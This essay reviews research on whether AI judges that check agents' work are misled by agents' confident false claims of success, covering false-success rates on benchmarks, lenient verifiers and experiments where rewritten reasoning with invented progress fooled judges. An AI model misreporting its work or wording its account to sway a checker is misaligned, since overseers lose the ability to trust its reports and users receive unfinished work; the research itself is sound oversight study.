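# Are AI checkers misled by false claims from the agents they check?

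## What does a checking model see, and when is it anchored?

An AI agent is a language model with tools. It receives a task in words, then reads files, runs commands or queries databases until it reports that the task is finished. Agents produce more work than people can read, so developers increasingly use another language model to examine material from the run and decide whether the work is correct and complete. Researchers call this model a judge, verifier, grader or overseer; here, "checker" means any of these. The checker often reads the agent's account of what it did. If that account is confident and false, the checker may pass work it would otherwise have failed.

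### Claims and evidence

Suppose an agent has to move 200 rows of data from one Postgres database to another, and it ends its run with the message "All 200 rows have been migrated." This example follows one in *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), a study of checkers that can query the database themselves.

The checker may now see five things. It usually has the task as the user wrote it. It may also have the finished work, here the new database, which only some checkers can open; the trace, which records the agent's reasoning, its commands and what the database returned; and the agent's closing message. The fifth is information left over from an earlier check. Brown and colleagues mention a human reviewer's note, a label from a cheaper first-pass screen, and a rubric written with a particular failure in mind. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) point out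 in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that when a system sends work back for revision, the previous round's score can also stay in the prompt as a line of metadata.

The closing message is a claim about the work, while the rows in the new database are evidence. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

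An agent's trace mixes claims and evidence. When the agent reasons that the rows must be there because the copy command finished, that is a claim. The database's reply to a count query is evidence, whatever the count. A reviewer's note is a claim, whoever wrote it. A sentence such as "I ran the count and got 200" is harder to classify because it is a claim about evidence, and models do not distinguish it well from actual evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and added a wrong answer that supposedly came from a lookup tool. Most of the models shifted toward the wrong answer nearly as much when a user merely reported the tool's answer as when the tool itself returned it.

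Evidence can also be weak. If the migration worked, the count would almost certainly be 200, but it would also be 200 if the agent had copied every row and garbled all the dates. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological literature, Nickerson (1998) calls an observation diagnostic to the extent that it fits one hypothesis and not its rivals. A row count is diagnostic of missing rows but is little help in detecting damaged ones.

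Prompt contamination means that a checker's prompt contains claims or verdicts that can sway the checker but are not evidence about the work. A checker may still decide correctly after reading a contaminated prompt. In a migration that Brown and colleagues describe, the checker confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and scored the run at 0.99. After the experimenters added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had already found requirements unmet, the checker confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the run at 0.70 and wrongly failed it.

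### Anchoring, sycophancy and confirmation bias

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune to give each subject a number between 0 and 100. Subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

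Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little. The starting point can also be one's own half-finished work. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same product running from 1 up to 8, and their median was 512. (The correct answer is 40,320.)

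The wheel's random number carries no information about the United Nations, so it should not move the answer at all. Claims about work usually carry some information, so a checker is anchored when a stated claim, score or verdict pulls its own verdict closer by more than the statement's value as evidence warrants. This definition describes only inputs and outputs. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) repeated the wheel test and variants of it on six small, now old open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. A higher anchor mostly shifted probability towards higher answers, but by very uneven amounts, and Valencia-Clavijo warns against inferring that the models share the human mechanism.

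Sycophancy is agreement with the person you are talking to. If the user who orders the check remarks "I think the migration went fine" and the checker agrees, that may be sycophancy. The agent's closing message comes from someone other than the user, so a checker that accepts it uncritically is not sycophantic in this strict sense. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) built a test on this difference in *BASIL*. They compare the probability a model states when the prompt contains no opinion, an unnamed third party's opinion, or the same opinion in the user's own voice. They count as sycophancy the shift in the user's case beyond the shift in the third party's.

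Deference to users may be one case of a general habit of giving too much weight to statements in the prompt, which would include an agent's statements about its own work. The models that Shapira and colleagues tested also followed false claims from other sources, and followed a credible-looking source far more often than the user. The user's false belief influenced the models about as much when the instructions named only a private grader as the reader.

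Nickerson defines confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor an existing belief or hypothesis. A checker would show this bias if it read the claim "all rows migrated", looked up the first ten rows, found them and stopped.

The papers use these words loosely. Brown and colleagues have "confirmation bias" in their subtitle, but the checker in their migration example looked at the right evidence, read it correctly and then gave way. That is closer to deference, a word they also use, along with "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists meanings of "sycophancy" in the literature that range from accepting false facts to endorsing a user's conduct in a personal conflict. What the experimenters put into the prompt and what they counted are safer guides than the label.

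### How far should a claim move a checker?

Believing the agent somewhat can be perfectly rational. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the agent's migrations succeed. The agent claims success after every one of those, and also after 75% of the migrations that fail. (Measured rates of false success are the matter of the next section.) In 100 runs there are then 60 true claims of success and, from the 40 failures, 30 false ones. A checker that has only the claim to go on is looking at one of 90 claimed successes, of which 60 are real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives the same answer:

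P(success | claim) = P(claim | success) × P(success) ÷ [P(claim | success) × P(success) + P(claim | failure) × P(failure)]

= (1 × 0.60) ÷ (1 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.40) = 0.60 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.67

So the claim should raise the checker's confidence from 60% to about 67%. A checker whose confidence rises further because of the claim alone, say to 90%, is anchored.

How much the claim should change the checker's estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the claim after a success divided by its probability after a failure. Here it is 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33. If the agent also claimed success after every failure, the ratio would be 1 and the claim would provide no evidence. If it did so after only 10% of failures, the same claim would justify 94% confidence that it had succeeded. A checker should therefore give a confident tone weight only to the extent that confident messages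 have accompanied finished work, and a checker that sees a single run has little way of knowing how closely the two are linked.

What the checker has already found also matters. Suppose it has counted the rows, compared their contents and reached 99% confidence that the migration worked. It then reads a note from an expert saying that the run failed. The expert is right nine times in ten and makes mistakes independently of the checker. The odds of success drop from 99:1 to 11:1, or about 92%, so the checker should be less confident but still pass the run.

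In experiments the true likelihoods are usually unknown, and researchers have worked around this in two ways. Atwell and colleagues ask the model for its prior probability and likelihoods, use Bayes' rule to calculate what its updated probability should be, and compare that with the probability it actually gives. They treat these "beliefs" as outputs and assume nothing about the model's inner states. This method needs no answer key, but it tests only whether the model's numbers are consistent with each other. The other way is to add a cue to the prompt, meaning a sentence or label that has no bearing on the truth. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew the earlier scores in their prompts at random. Brown and colleagues gave each run a note that contradicted whatever verdict the checker had reached without one.

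A checker that shifts its verdict in such experiments is not necessarily irrational. Nobody told it that the score was random or the expert fictitious, and a real expert's note would deserve some weight. Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the answer turned out right. By that standard, a false note can mislead a checker that reasons well. This defense is much weaker when the checker already has decisive evidence, as the sum with the expert shows. Whether or not the shift was reasonable, the false note produced a wrong verdict.

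A checker that ignored all claims would also ignore correct ones. In the multiple-choice tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also followed a credible source much less often (27% against 98%), including when the source was right.

### Counting errors, and telling leniency from confusion

This example again uses 100 runs, 60 good and 40 bad, and all its counts are invented. A checker passes 8 of the 40 bad runs, so its false-accept rate, the share of wrong or incomplete work that it passes, is 20%. Many papers call this the false positive rate. The checker also fails 6 of the 60 good runs, a false-reject rate of 10%. In total, it judges 86 of the 100 runs correctly.

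Next, an experimenter adds a reviewer's note to every prompt saying that the work is complete. The checker now passes four more bad runs and three more good ones. The four are harmful flips, where the note turns a correct verdict wrong, and the three are helpful flips, where it turns a wrong verdict correct. Brown and colleagues divide the harmful flips by the number of verdicts that were originally correct, and the helpful flips by the number that were originally wrong. The harmful flip rate is therefore 4 of 86, or 5%, and the helpful flip rate is 3 of 14, or 21%, even though there were more harmful flips. Accuracy falls only from 86% to 85%, while the false-accept rate rises from 20% to 30%.

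Suppose a different note, note B, had also brought the false-accept rate to 30% but had raised the number of good runs failed from 6 to 9. It would have changed the checker in a different way, which we can describe with signal detection theory, used by psychologists to study how observers pick out a signal from noise. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) describes an observer who receives evidence from one of two overlapping distributions, signal or noise, and responds according to a threshold. For a checker, the signal is a fault in the work. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two distributions and measures how well the checker can tell bad work from good. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold and measures how much evidence of a fault the checker needs before it fails a run.

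Let H be the share of bad runs that the checker fails and FA the share of good runs that it fails. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a study of when models refuse requests, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z turns a proportion into units of the normal curve. With faults as the signal, a higher c means a more lenient checker.

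| Invented counts | No note | Note A ("complete") | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs passed, of 40 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Good runs failed, of 60 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 86 | 85 | 79 |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.17 | 1.56 |
| c | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.26 |

Note A has made the checker more lenient and left its eye for faults about as good as it was. Note B has left the threshold almost where it was and made the checker worse at telling good work from bad. The false-accept rate is 30% either way, and only the false rejections separate the two cases. The difference matters for the remedy, since a stricter pass mark can undo a shift in the threshold, while no pass mark restores lost discrimination. (The formulas assume that both distributions have the same spread, and they break down at rates of exactly 0 or 1, so small samples need a correction.)

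The title of *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports a shift towards leniency. The threshold can also move the other way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) contrasts two hypotheses about long, rigorous-looking traces. They may make errors harder to catch, which would lower d′, or they may invite doubt and make the overseer reject correct work more often, which would lower c.

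Some checkers give a score instead of a verdict, and many papers report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for them. AUROC is the share of good–bad pairs in which the good run has the higher score, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A study that reports only AUROC will miss the effect of a false claim unless the claim changes how good runs rank against bad ones. Suppose three good runs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two bad runs score 0.7 and 0.3. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.83. If a false claim adds 0.1 to every score, AUROC stays the same, but the bad run that now scores 0.8 clears a pass mark of 0.75. If the claim instead raises only the bad runs, to 0.85 and 0.65, three of the six pairs are in the right order and AUROC falls to 0.5.

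## How often do agents report success falsely, and do checkers notice?

A false success is a run in which the agent reports that the task is done but the environment shows that it is not. To count these runs, researchers need a record of the outcome that does not depend on anything the agent wrote. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used two benchmarks that keep such a record, tau2-bench and AppWorld, and tested whether language models could pick out the false successes.

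### Rates of false success

tau2-bench simulates customer service. One model plays a customer who wants a refund or a different flight, the agent handles the request with the company's tools, and a program compares the final database with the state the task called for. Advani took 9,876 runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard, produced by eight frontier models of late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 1,730 failed.

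Advani sorted the failed runs by searching each closing message for two sets of phrases. The first set contains claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set". The second contains admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot", "unable to process" and "shall I proceed". A failed run is a false success if its closing message matches only the first set, an honest failure if it matches only the second, and ambiguous if it matches both or neither.

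| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of the failed runs. Most runs succeeded, so a claim of success was usually true. In retail, 3,134 runs succeeded and about 420 were false successes. Assuming every successful run also ended with a claim of success, and excluding ambiguous runs, about 88% of the claims were true. The same calculation for telecom gives more than 99%.

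In telecom, unlike the other two domains, the simulated customer can also act on the environment and see whether the problem is fixed. Advani suggests that this independent check suppresses false claims, but only as a hypothesis, because the evidence comes from one domain with 15 false successes. The phrase lists may also lower the measured rate. They mention refunds, reservations and orders but nothing specific to phone repairs, so a closing message like "your data is working again" would match neither set. Even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the airline rate.

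GPT-5.2 falsely reported success in 13% of its failures, the two Claude models in 30–35% and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but Advani read its reasoning in these runs and found that it mostly argued that the action should have worked, without looking up whether it had.

AppWorld sets tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a status field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. The agents are older, built on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they write "success" whenever they finish, and excluded runs that stopped without writing a status. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8%.

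This percentage depends heavily on the filter. The two designs that Advani kept also produced 1,042 runs with no status. If we count those as failures without a claim, the rate drops to 49%. But these agents succeeded so rarely that about seven in ten of their 2,014 reports of success were false. The rate of false claims after failure is almost the same as in the Bayes example above, but here a report of success should raise a checker's confidence only from 24% to 29%.

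When agents failed, they falsely reported success more often on the easiest AppWorld tasks (88% of failures) than on the hardest (70%). On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely reported success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure.

The tau2-bench labels need more caution than the AppWorld ones because they are based on the agent's wording. A human reader checked 200 failed runs and agreed with 91.5% of the labels, but Advani had left ambiguous runs out of this sample. Phrase lists also cannot separate false claims from true ones made in failed runs. For example, an agent may truthfully say "Your refund has been processed" and then fail the task by changing the wrong order. tau2-bench gives only a pass or a fail for the whole task, so some of the 616 false successes may be accurate reports of partly completed work.

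### Can checkers pick out the false successes?

Advani next gave about 300 of the tau2-bench runs to five checkers, all from 2025 or earlier: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The sample had roughly equal numbers of false successes, true successes and honest failures. Each checker read the transcript, without access to the database, then judged whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence in that verdict.

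The scores below are AUROCs for ranking false successes as more likely to have failed than true successes, so 0.5 is chance.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Closing message removed | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| All agent prose removed | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
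| Checklist of five criteria | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Turn-by-turn review | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Task specification added | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | – |

No combination got above 0.65, even when Advani tried a prompt warning that agents sometimes claim completion without carrying out the required actions.

Advani's explanation is that the checkers anchor on the agent's confident closing message. As evidence, Advani reports that GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, to runs that closed with a claim of completion than to runs that closed with an admission of failure. But the comparison is between different runs, and an agent's admission that it could not do the task is good evidence of failure, which a sensible checker would take into account.

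A related result has the same weakness. When Advani had the checkers rank false successes against honest failures, every checker's AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30 under all five main prompts. Both groups of runs had failed, so a perfect checker would give them all the same score and get an AUROC of 0.5. The low figures therefore don't support Advani's description of the checkers as anti-correlated with the truth, but they do show that false successes looked more finished to the checkers than honest failures did. This was true even when the prompt contained no agent prose, so something in the tool calls must also have made false successes look more finished.

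Removing the closing message raised AUROC for four of the five checkers, by between 0.004 and 0.076, and slightly lowered it for DeepSeek-R1. The average rose from 0.53 to 0.56, and was 0.54 when all of the agent's prose was removed. These differences are small, since each AUROC is based on about 200 runs and is uncertain by roughly 0.08 either way. The checkers were close to guessing with or without the closing message, which suggests that it was not the main cause of their poor performance. Their larger problem seems to have been that they could not work out from the tool calls whether the right thing had happened.

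Missing information may explain a little of this. Adding the task specification, with its list of expected actions, to the full transcript raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, while Llama's did not change. Advani argues that missing information is not a factor, because Sonnet scored 0.640 without the specification, but that score comes from a prompt that also left out the closing message.

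The paper's best evidence for anchoring is a small test in an appendix. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success, and Advani left the tool calls unchanged. Among the 45 runs with explicit failure phrases, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, as checkers, each changed their verdict on 11, or 24%. So wording alone swayed these checkers in some cases. But the rewriting both removed a true admission and added a false claim, so the 24% reflects both effects.

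The AppWorld checkers saw no closing message that could sway them, only the list of calls the agent had made to the apps and, in some conditions, the task. GPT-4o had the best result, an AUROC of 0.54, after a hint that calls which only read data cannot complete a task that requires a change. Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC fell from 0.37 when it saw only the calls to 0.27 when it also got the task and the hint. Advani thinks the checkers took long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of completion.

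We cannot tell from the AppWorld figures how many false successes the checkers would have passed, so the figures are not strong evidence that checkers fail even without prose to mislead them. All 200 runs in the test were failures, half of them false successes and half honest failures. A checker that correctly failed every run with equal confidence would have scored 0.5.

### What simple text classifiers found

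Advani also trained classifiers with no built-in knowledge of the tasks. They count words and pairs of words in a run, give more weight to rarer ones, and learn from labelled examples which ones go with false success. On tau2-bench tasks not in the training data, these classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85, and a small neural language model trained on the same runs did no better. On AppWorld, where the classifiers counted the agent's calls instead of words, the best one reached 0.95. Reading a lot of data and then finishing was typical of false success there, while repeatedly trying to place an order was typical of honest failure.

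The tau2-bench result suggests that the transcripts contain useful signs of failure that the checkers missed. But the classifiers learned from thousands of labelled runs, while the checkers had none. The labelling also favoured the classifiers, because every false success contains a phrase from the first set by definition, whereas Advani did not select the true successes by their wording. To test for this, Advani trained one classifier on everything except the closing message and another on the closing message alone. They scored 0.924 and 0.934, which is evidence that wording alone does not explain the result. However, both scores are at the level Advani got when runs of the same task could appear in both training and testing, which lets a classifier learn which tasks tend to fail. When a classifier was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC was only 0.66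 to 0.70, not far above Sonnet's best. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to 0.83.

Comparing the classifier with the checkers on AppWorld is unfair. The classifier learned to tell false successes from honest failures, but the checkers had to judge whether the agent had completed the task, which it had not done in either kind of run.

A more practical comparison in the paper also has a problem. Advani reports that when each method flags the 10% of runs it rates most suspicious, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and Sonnet 4.5 catches 13%. False successes made up 50% of the runs the classifier flagged and 58% of those Sonnet flagged. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs in the classifier's sample were false successes, compared with about 45% in Sonnet's. In Sonnet's sample, even a perfect checker could catch at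 most 22% of false successes by flagging 10% of runs. The difference in AUROC, 0.83 against 0.64, is not affected by this.

### Verifiers that pass too much

Advani reports how well checkers rank runs but not how many bad runs they would pass. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, measured this for software and data tasks that three agents share. A Planner reads the full requirements and writes instructions. An Executor edits the files and runs commands but sees only a summary of the requirements. A Verifier reads the full requirements and decides whether the work passes. It can open the Executor's files, test logs and messages but cannot run anything itself, so its evidence about whether the code works comes from logs the Executor chose to produce. It is prompted to pass the work only when all requirements are satisfied. A script then grades the work independently.

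Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini took turns in the three roles. In 1,083 runs with a verdict, the Verifiers accepted 49.4% of the work that failed the script and rejected 6.6% of the work that passed it. The table also gives d′ (how well the Verifier tells bad work from good) and c (how lenient it is), calculated from the counts.

| Verifier | Failing work accepted | Passing work rejected | d′ | c |
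|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60%) | 0 of 98 (0%) | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77%) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36%) | 4 of 121 (3%) | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| All | 384 of 778 (49%) | 20 of 305 (7%) | 1.5 | 0.7 |

(Because Haiku rejected no passing work, its d′ and c are calculated with half a run added to each count.)

All three Verifiers were lenient, but they differed in ways the overall figure doesn't show. Haiku could tell good work from bad about as well as GPT-5.4 Mini but was much more willing to pass work, so a stricter threshold would help. Gemini 3 Flash could barely tell good work from bad.

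The 49.4% false-accept rate is uncertain. Another 942 runs ended without a valid verdict, often because of timeouts or errors in the test system, and counting those as rejections lowers the rate to 22.3%. The script may also have failed some acceptable work, since a submission had to pass every check. Kim and colleagues audited a smaller set of tasks for this kind of problem, and the rate on those was 38.7%.

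Kim and colleagues examined the 384 false accepts. Some verdicts, mostly from Gemini 3 Flash, repeated the Executor's claim of completion without checking it against the requirements. Others, mostly from Haiku, approved the work without looking at the Executor's evidence. The first pattern would be expected if the Executor's claims anchored the Verifiers, but a Verifier that passes nearly everything could also repeat a claim to justify a decision it would have made anyway. Distinguishing these explanations would require giving the Verifier the same submissions with and without the Executor's claim, and the study always included the claim. The results therefore show leniency without establishing whether anchoring caused it.

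Part of the leniency may come from the set-up. Kim and colleagues also ran 11 sessions in which people filled all three roles, with the same restrictions on what each could see and do. The human verifiers approved the work every time. When the researchers regraded the work, none of it passed every check, but they could not fully reproduce the original test environment, so some good work may have failed.

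The same study contains a clear case of prompt contamination. To check whether the script's grades were plausible, Kim and colleagues asked three models to judge 285 runs. When the prompt included the script's verdict, the models' agreement with each other was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the verdict, it was 0.07. Gemini 3 Flash passed 15% of the runs with the verdict and 53% without it. It was reasonable for the models to follow the script, but this meant their agreement was not independent evidence that its grades were right, and Kim and colleagues do not use it as such.

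A lenient Verifier can be worse than none. In a separate experiment on 155 tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the Verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. The Verifier could send work back, and in one bug fix its request for an unnecessary safeguard led the Executor to break a test that had been passing.

### Agents that check their own work

A checker can miss errors even when no other agent misleads it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and several smaller Qwen models, on 89 command-line tasks from TerminalBench 2.1. The same model does the work and checks it, and it can run any command.

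Three language models read each run and marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. Luo and colleagues replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's own tests on the result. This let them compare what the agent's next checks found with whether the solution was correct. In one run, for example, GLM-5.2 completed a mathematical proof, ran the proof checker on it, and repaired the proof after the checker rejected it.

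The agents checked their first solution in 99.5% of cases without being told to. Of the wrong solutions, 61.4% failed these checks, and 92.7% of the solutions that failed were wrong. Passing was a much less reliable sign, since only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct, compared with 31.9% of all first solutions.

The 61.4% is a broad count in that it includes cases where a check's output plainly contradicted the task but the agent at first failed to notice, though it covers only the first round of checks. It also depends on labels assigned by models. In a trial on 20 runs, 77% to 87% of the models' labels matched those of human reviewers.

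The stronger agents detected a smaller share of their own errors. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 50% of its wrong solutions and Claude Opus 4.8's exposed 58%, compared with 70% for the small Qwen3.5-9B. About half of the stronger agents' first solutions were correct, compared with 12% of the Qwen model's, so their mistakes may have been harder to find. Agents failed to fix about half of the errors their checks exposed. Luo and colleagues then trained three Qwen3.5 models on examples of a stronger model checking and fixing the smaller model's first solution. After this training, Qwen3.5-27B solved 63% of tasks, up from 46%, partly because it corrected more wrong solutions.

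Another agent's closing message could not have misled these agents. They may have been too confident in their own work or chosen checks that could not reveal the fault, and the study does not distinguish between the two. In this study, a check that a file exists counts as a pass even if the contents are wrong, just as a row count would not reveal garbled dates. An agent that stops after such a check may report success in good faith, and its claim to have checked the work will be true.

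## Does a confident false claim change the verdict when the work is the same?

The TeamBench study could not separate the effect of an agent's claims from plain leniency. To do that, an experimenter has to show a checker the same work with different claims. Researchers have obtained these claims in several ways, and each way distorts the comparison differently.

### Ways to imitate a confident agent

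One source is false reports that agents actually wrote, such as those Advani collected from leaderboard runs. Their wording is realistic, but runs that end with a confident report may also differ from other runs in the work itself. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three language models judge code patches from 35 agents without showing them the agents' messages. The judges passed failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half, after adjustment for differences between the tasks. If capable agents also write more confidently, comparing their runs with others will make an effect of better-looking code look like an effect of the wording.

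An experimenter can also instruct an agent to sound confident before it starts work. The text fits the run because the agent writes it while working. But the instruction can change the agent's actions as well as its wording. For example, an agent told to treat every problem as minor might skip a retry that would have fixed a problem.

Rewriting the agent's account after the run avoids this, since the actions and their results don't change. But a rewrite usually changes several things at once, as Advani's rewritten closing messages did. It also carries the style of the model that wrote it.

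The most precise method is to add a single claim to a finished trace, as Brown and colleagues did with their reviewer's note. They could then vary the claim's source, certainty or position without changing anything else. But the note was worded as a domain expert's pre-screening, which no agent would write about its own work, and a checker may treat such a note as part of its instructions. The note had only about half as much effect when they put it in the middle of the trace, in the agent's voice. Results from planted notes may therefore overstate how much an agent's own claims affect a checker.

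### A paired test

A sound test would show a checker each piece of work several times, changing only the accompanying text. In the migration example, the test would need both failed and successful migrations, with four versions of the prompt for each.

| Text added to the work | Failed migration | Successful migration |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline |
| Neutral text of equal length | Effect of extra text | Effect of extra text |
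| Claim that all rows arrived | False claim | True claim |
| Claim that rows are missing | True claim | False claim |

The neutral text could give the run's start time and the server's name. The effect of the claim itself is the false-accept rate with the false claim of success minus the rate with the neutral text. The checker's verdicts on the successful migrations show whether the claim has made it more lenient or worse at telling good work from bad.

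The checker also has to judge each version more than once, because its verdicts vary even when the prompt stays the same. When Li sent the same patches to the same judges a second time, only 88% to 92% of the verdicts matched, though the second round came much later, so changes on the providers' side may explain some of the difference. An experimenter who adds a sentence and attributes every changed verdict to it could therefore find a flip rate of around 10% even if the sentence has no effect. To guard against this, Brown and colleagues had the checker judge each run three times with the note and three times without it, then compared the majority verdicts. In a related test, they found that a note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length.

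None of the experiments below fills every cell of the table. The one that comes closest, by Li, also has the most surprising result.

### Rewritten reasoning in web tasks

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) is the main study of rewritten accounts. Its agents use a web browser to book, shop and find information. The checkers are vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They see the task, the agent's actions, its reasoning before each action, and screenshots of the pages, but they can't use the browser themselves.

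The study begins with a live comparison of two agents built on GPT-5 mini, using 50 tasks. One agent was told to report problems plainly, and the other was told to write confidently and present problems as minor. Their true success rates were nearly identical, but GLM-4.1V overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o overestimated it by 22.9 points.

On 50 tasks, that is about ten or eleven runs, and confidence cannot account for all of them. In the larger experiment described next, the same two judges passed about 30% of failed runs with unaltered reasoning, so they would probably have overrated the plain agent somewhat too. The judges did give the confident agent higher success rates than the plain one, but the instructions could have affected the agents' actions. For that reason, the study went on to rewrite finished runs.

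The experiment used 800 runs on 659 tasks. The published rates imply that 360 of the runs failed and 440 succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the agent's reasoning but left every action and screenshot unchanged. Two kinds of rewrite were meant to change only the style, making the agent sound either confident or careful and deliberate. The other three added misleading content by inventing progress, blaming the website for problems that had not occurred, or reinterpreting the task so that the agent's actions seemed to fulfil it. Nine judges from 2024 and 2025 then decided whether each run had succeeded.

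In one run, the user wanted a hotel stay starting on 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the error and failed the run. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to include a false claim that it had selected the right date, Gemini passed the run, even though the record still contained the wrong click.

The confident style alone raised false-accept rates by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the careful style raised them by less. Invented progress raised them by 20 to 30 points on GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, but other judges were harder to mislead. The table shows the results for invented progress on four judges.

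| Judge | False accepts, original | False accepts, rewritten | Rise in points | Relative rise | Change in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6% | 14% | 7.5 | 117% | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 23% | 7.5 | 48% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 56% | 27 | 94% | 0.7 |
| Pixtral-12B | 42% | 78% | 36 | 86% | 1.0 |

The relative rise is misleading here because it is largest for o4-mini, which passed only about 27 more of the 360 failed runs after the rewriting, while GPT-4o passed about 98 more. The study's abstract says that rewriting can inflate false positive rates by "up to 90%", which is also a relative increase, not a rise in percentage points.

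A judge that already passes many failures may have more borderline cases that a false claim could turn into passes, which would make its change in percentage points larger. The last column therefore uses the normal-curve units introduced earlier for d′ and c, in which the same shift in threshold gives the same number whatever the starting rate. The ranking changes little, and the thresholds of GPT-4o and Pixtral-12B moved about two to three times as far as those of o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, so a lenient starting point doesn't explain the whole difference.

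Ordinary accuracy also doesn't predict which judges will resist false claims. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same F1 score on the original runs (0.850 and 0.855). F1 combines how many of the successes a judge finds with how often its passes are right. GPT-4o reached its score by passing more runs, both successful and failed, and F1 only partly reflects this difference.

The models may be misled because they read images poorly and rely on the text instead. To test this, the experimenters replaced the screenshots with written captions and repeated the invented-progress test on GPT-4o. Its false-accept rate still rose by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 with screenshots. Weak vision may therefore explain some of the effect, but GPT-4o also accepted the agent's claims when the captions did not support them.

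The judges' explanations suggest that they erred in several ways. Some repeated the agent's claim without checking it against the actions, as in the hotel booking. Others counted thorough effort as completion, relaxed the task's requirements without saying so, or accepted a workaround because the agent had blamed the website. Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it.

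### How strong is this evidence?

The design rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that confident agents did different work. Its main gap is that it has no neutral rewrite, which would change the words but keep the tone and the claims. The careful, deliberate style is a rough substitute because it also replaced the original text with text written by Claude and added no new facts. Its effect was small, so rewriting alone is unlikely to explain the large effect of invented progress.

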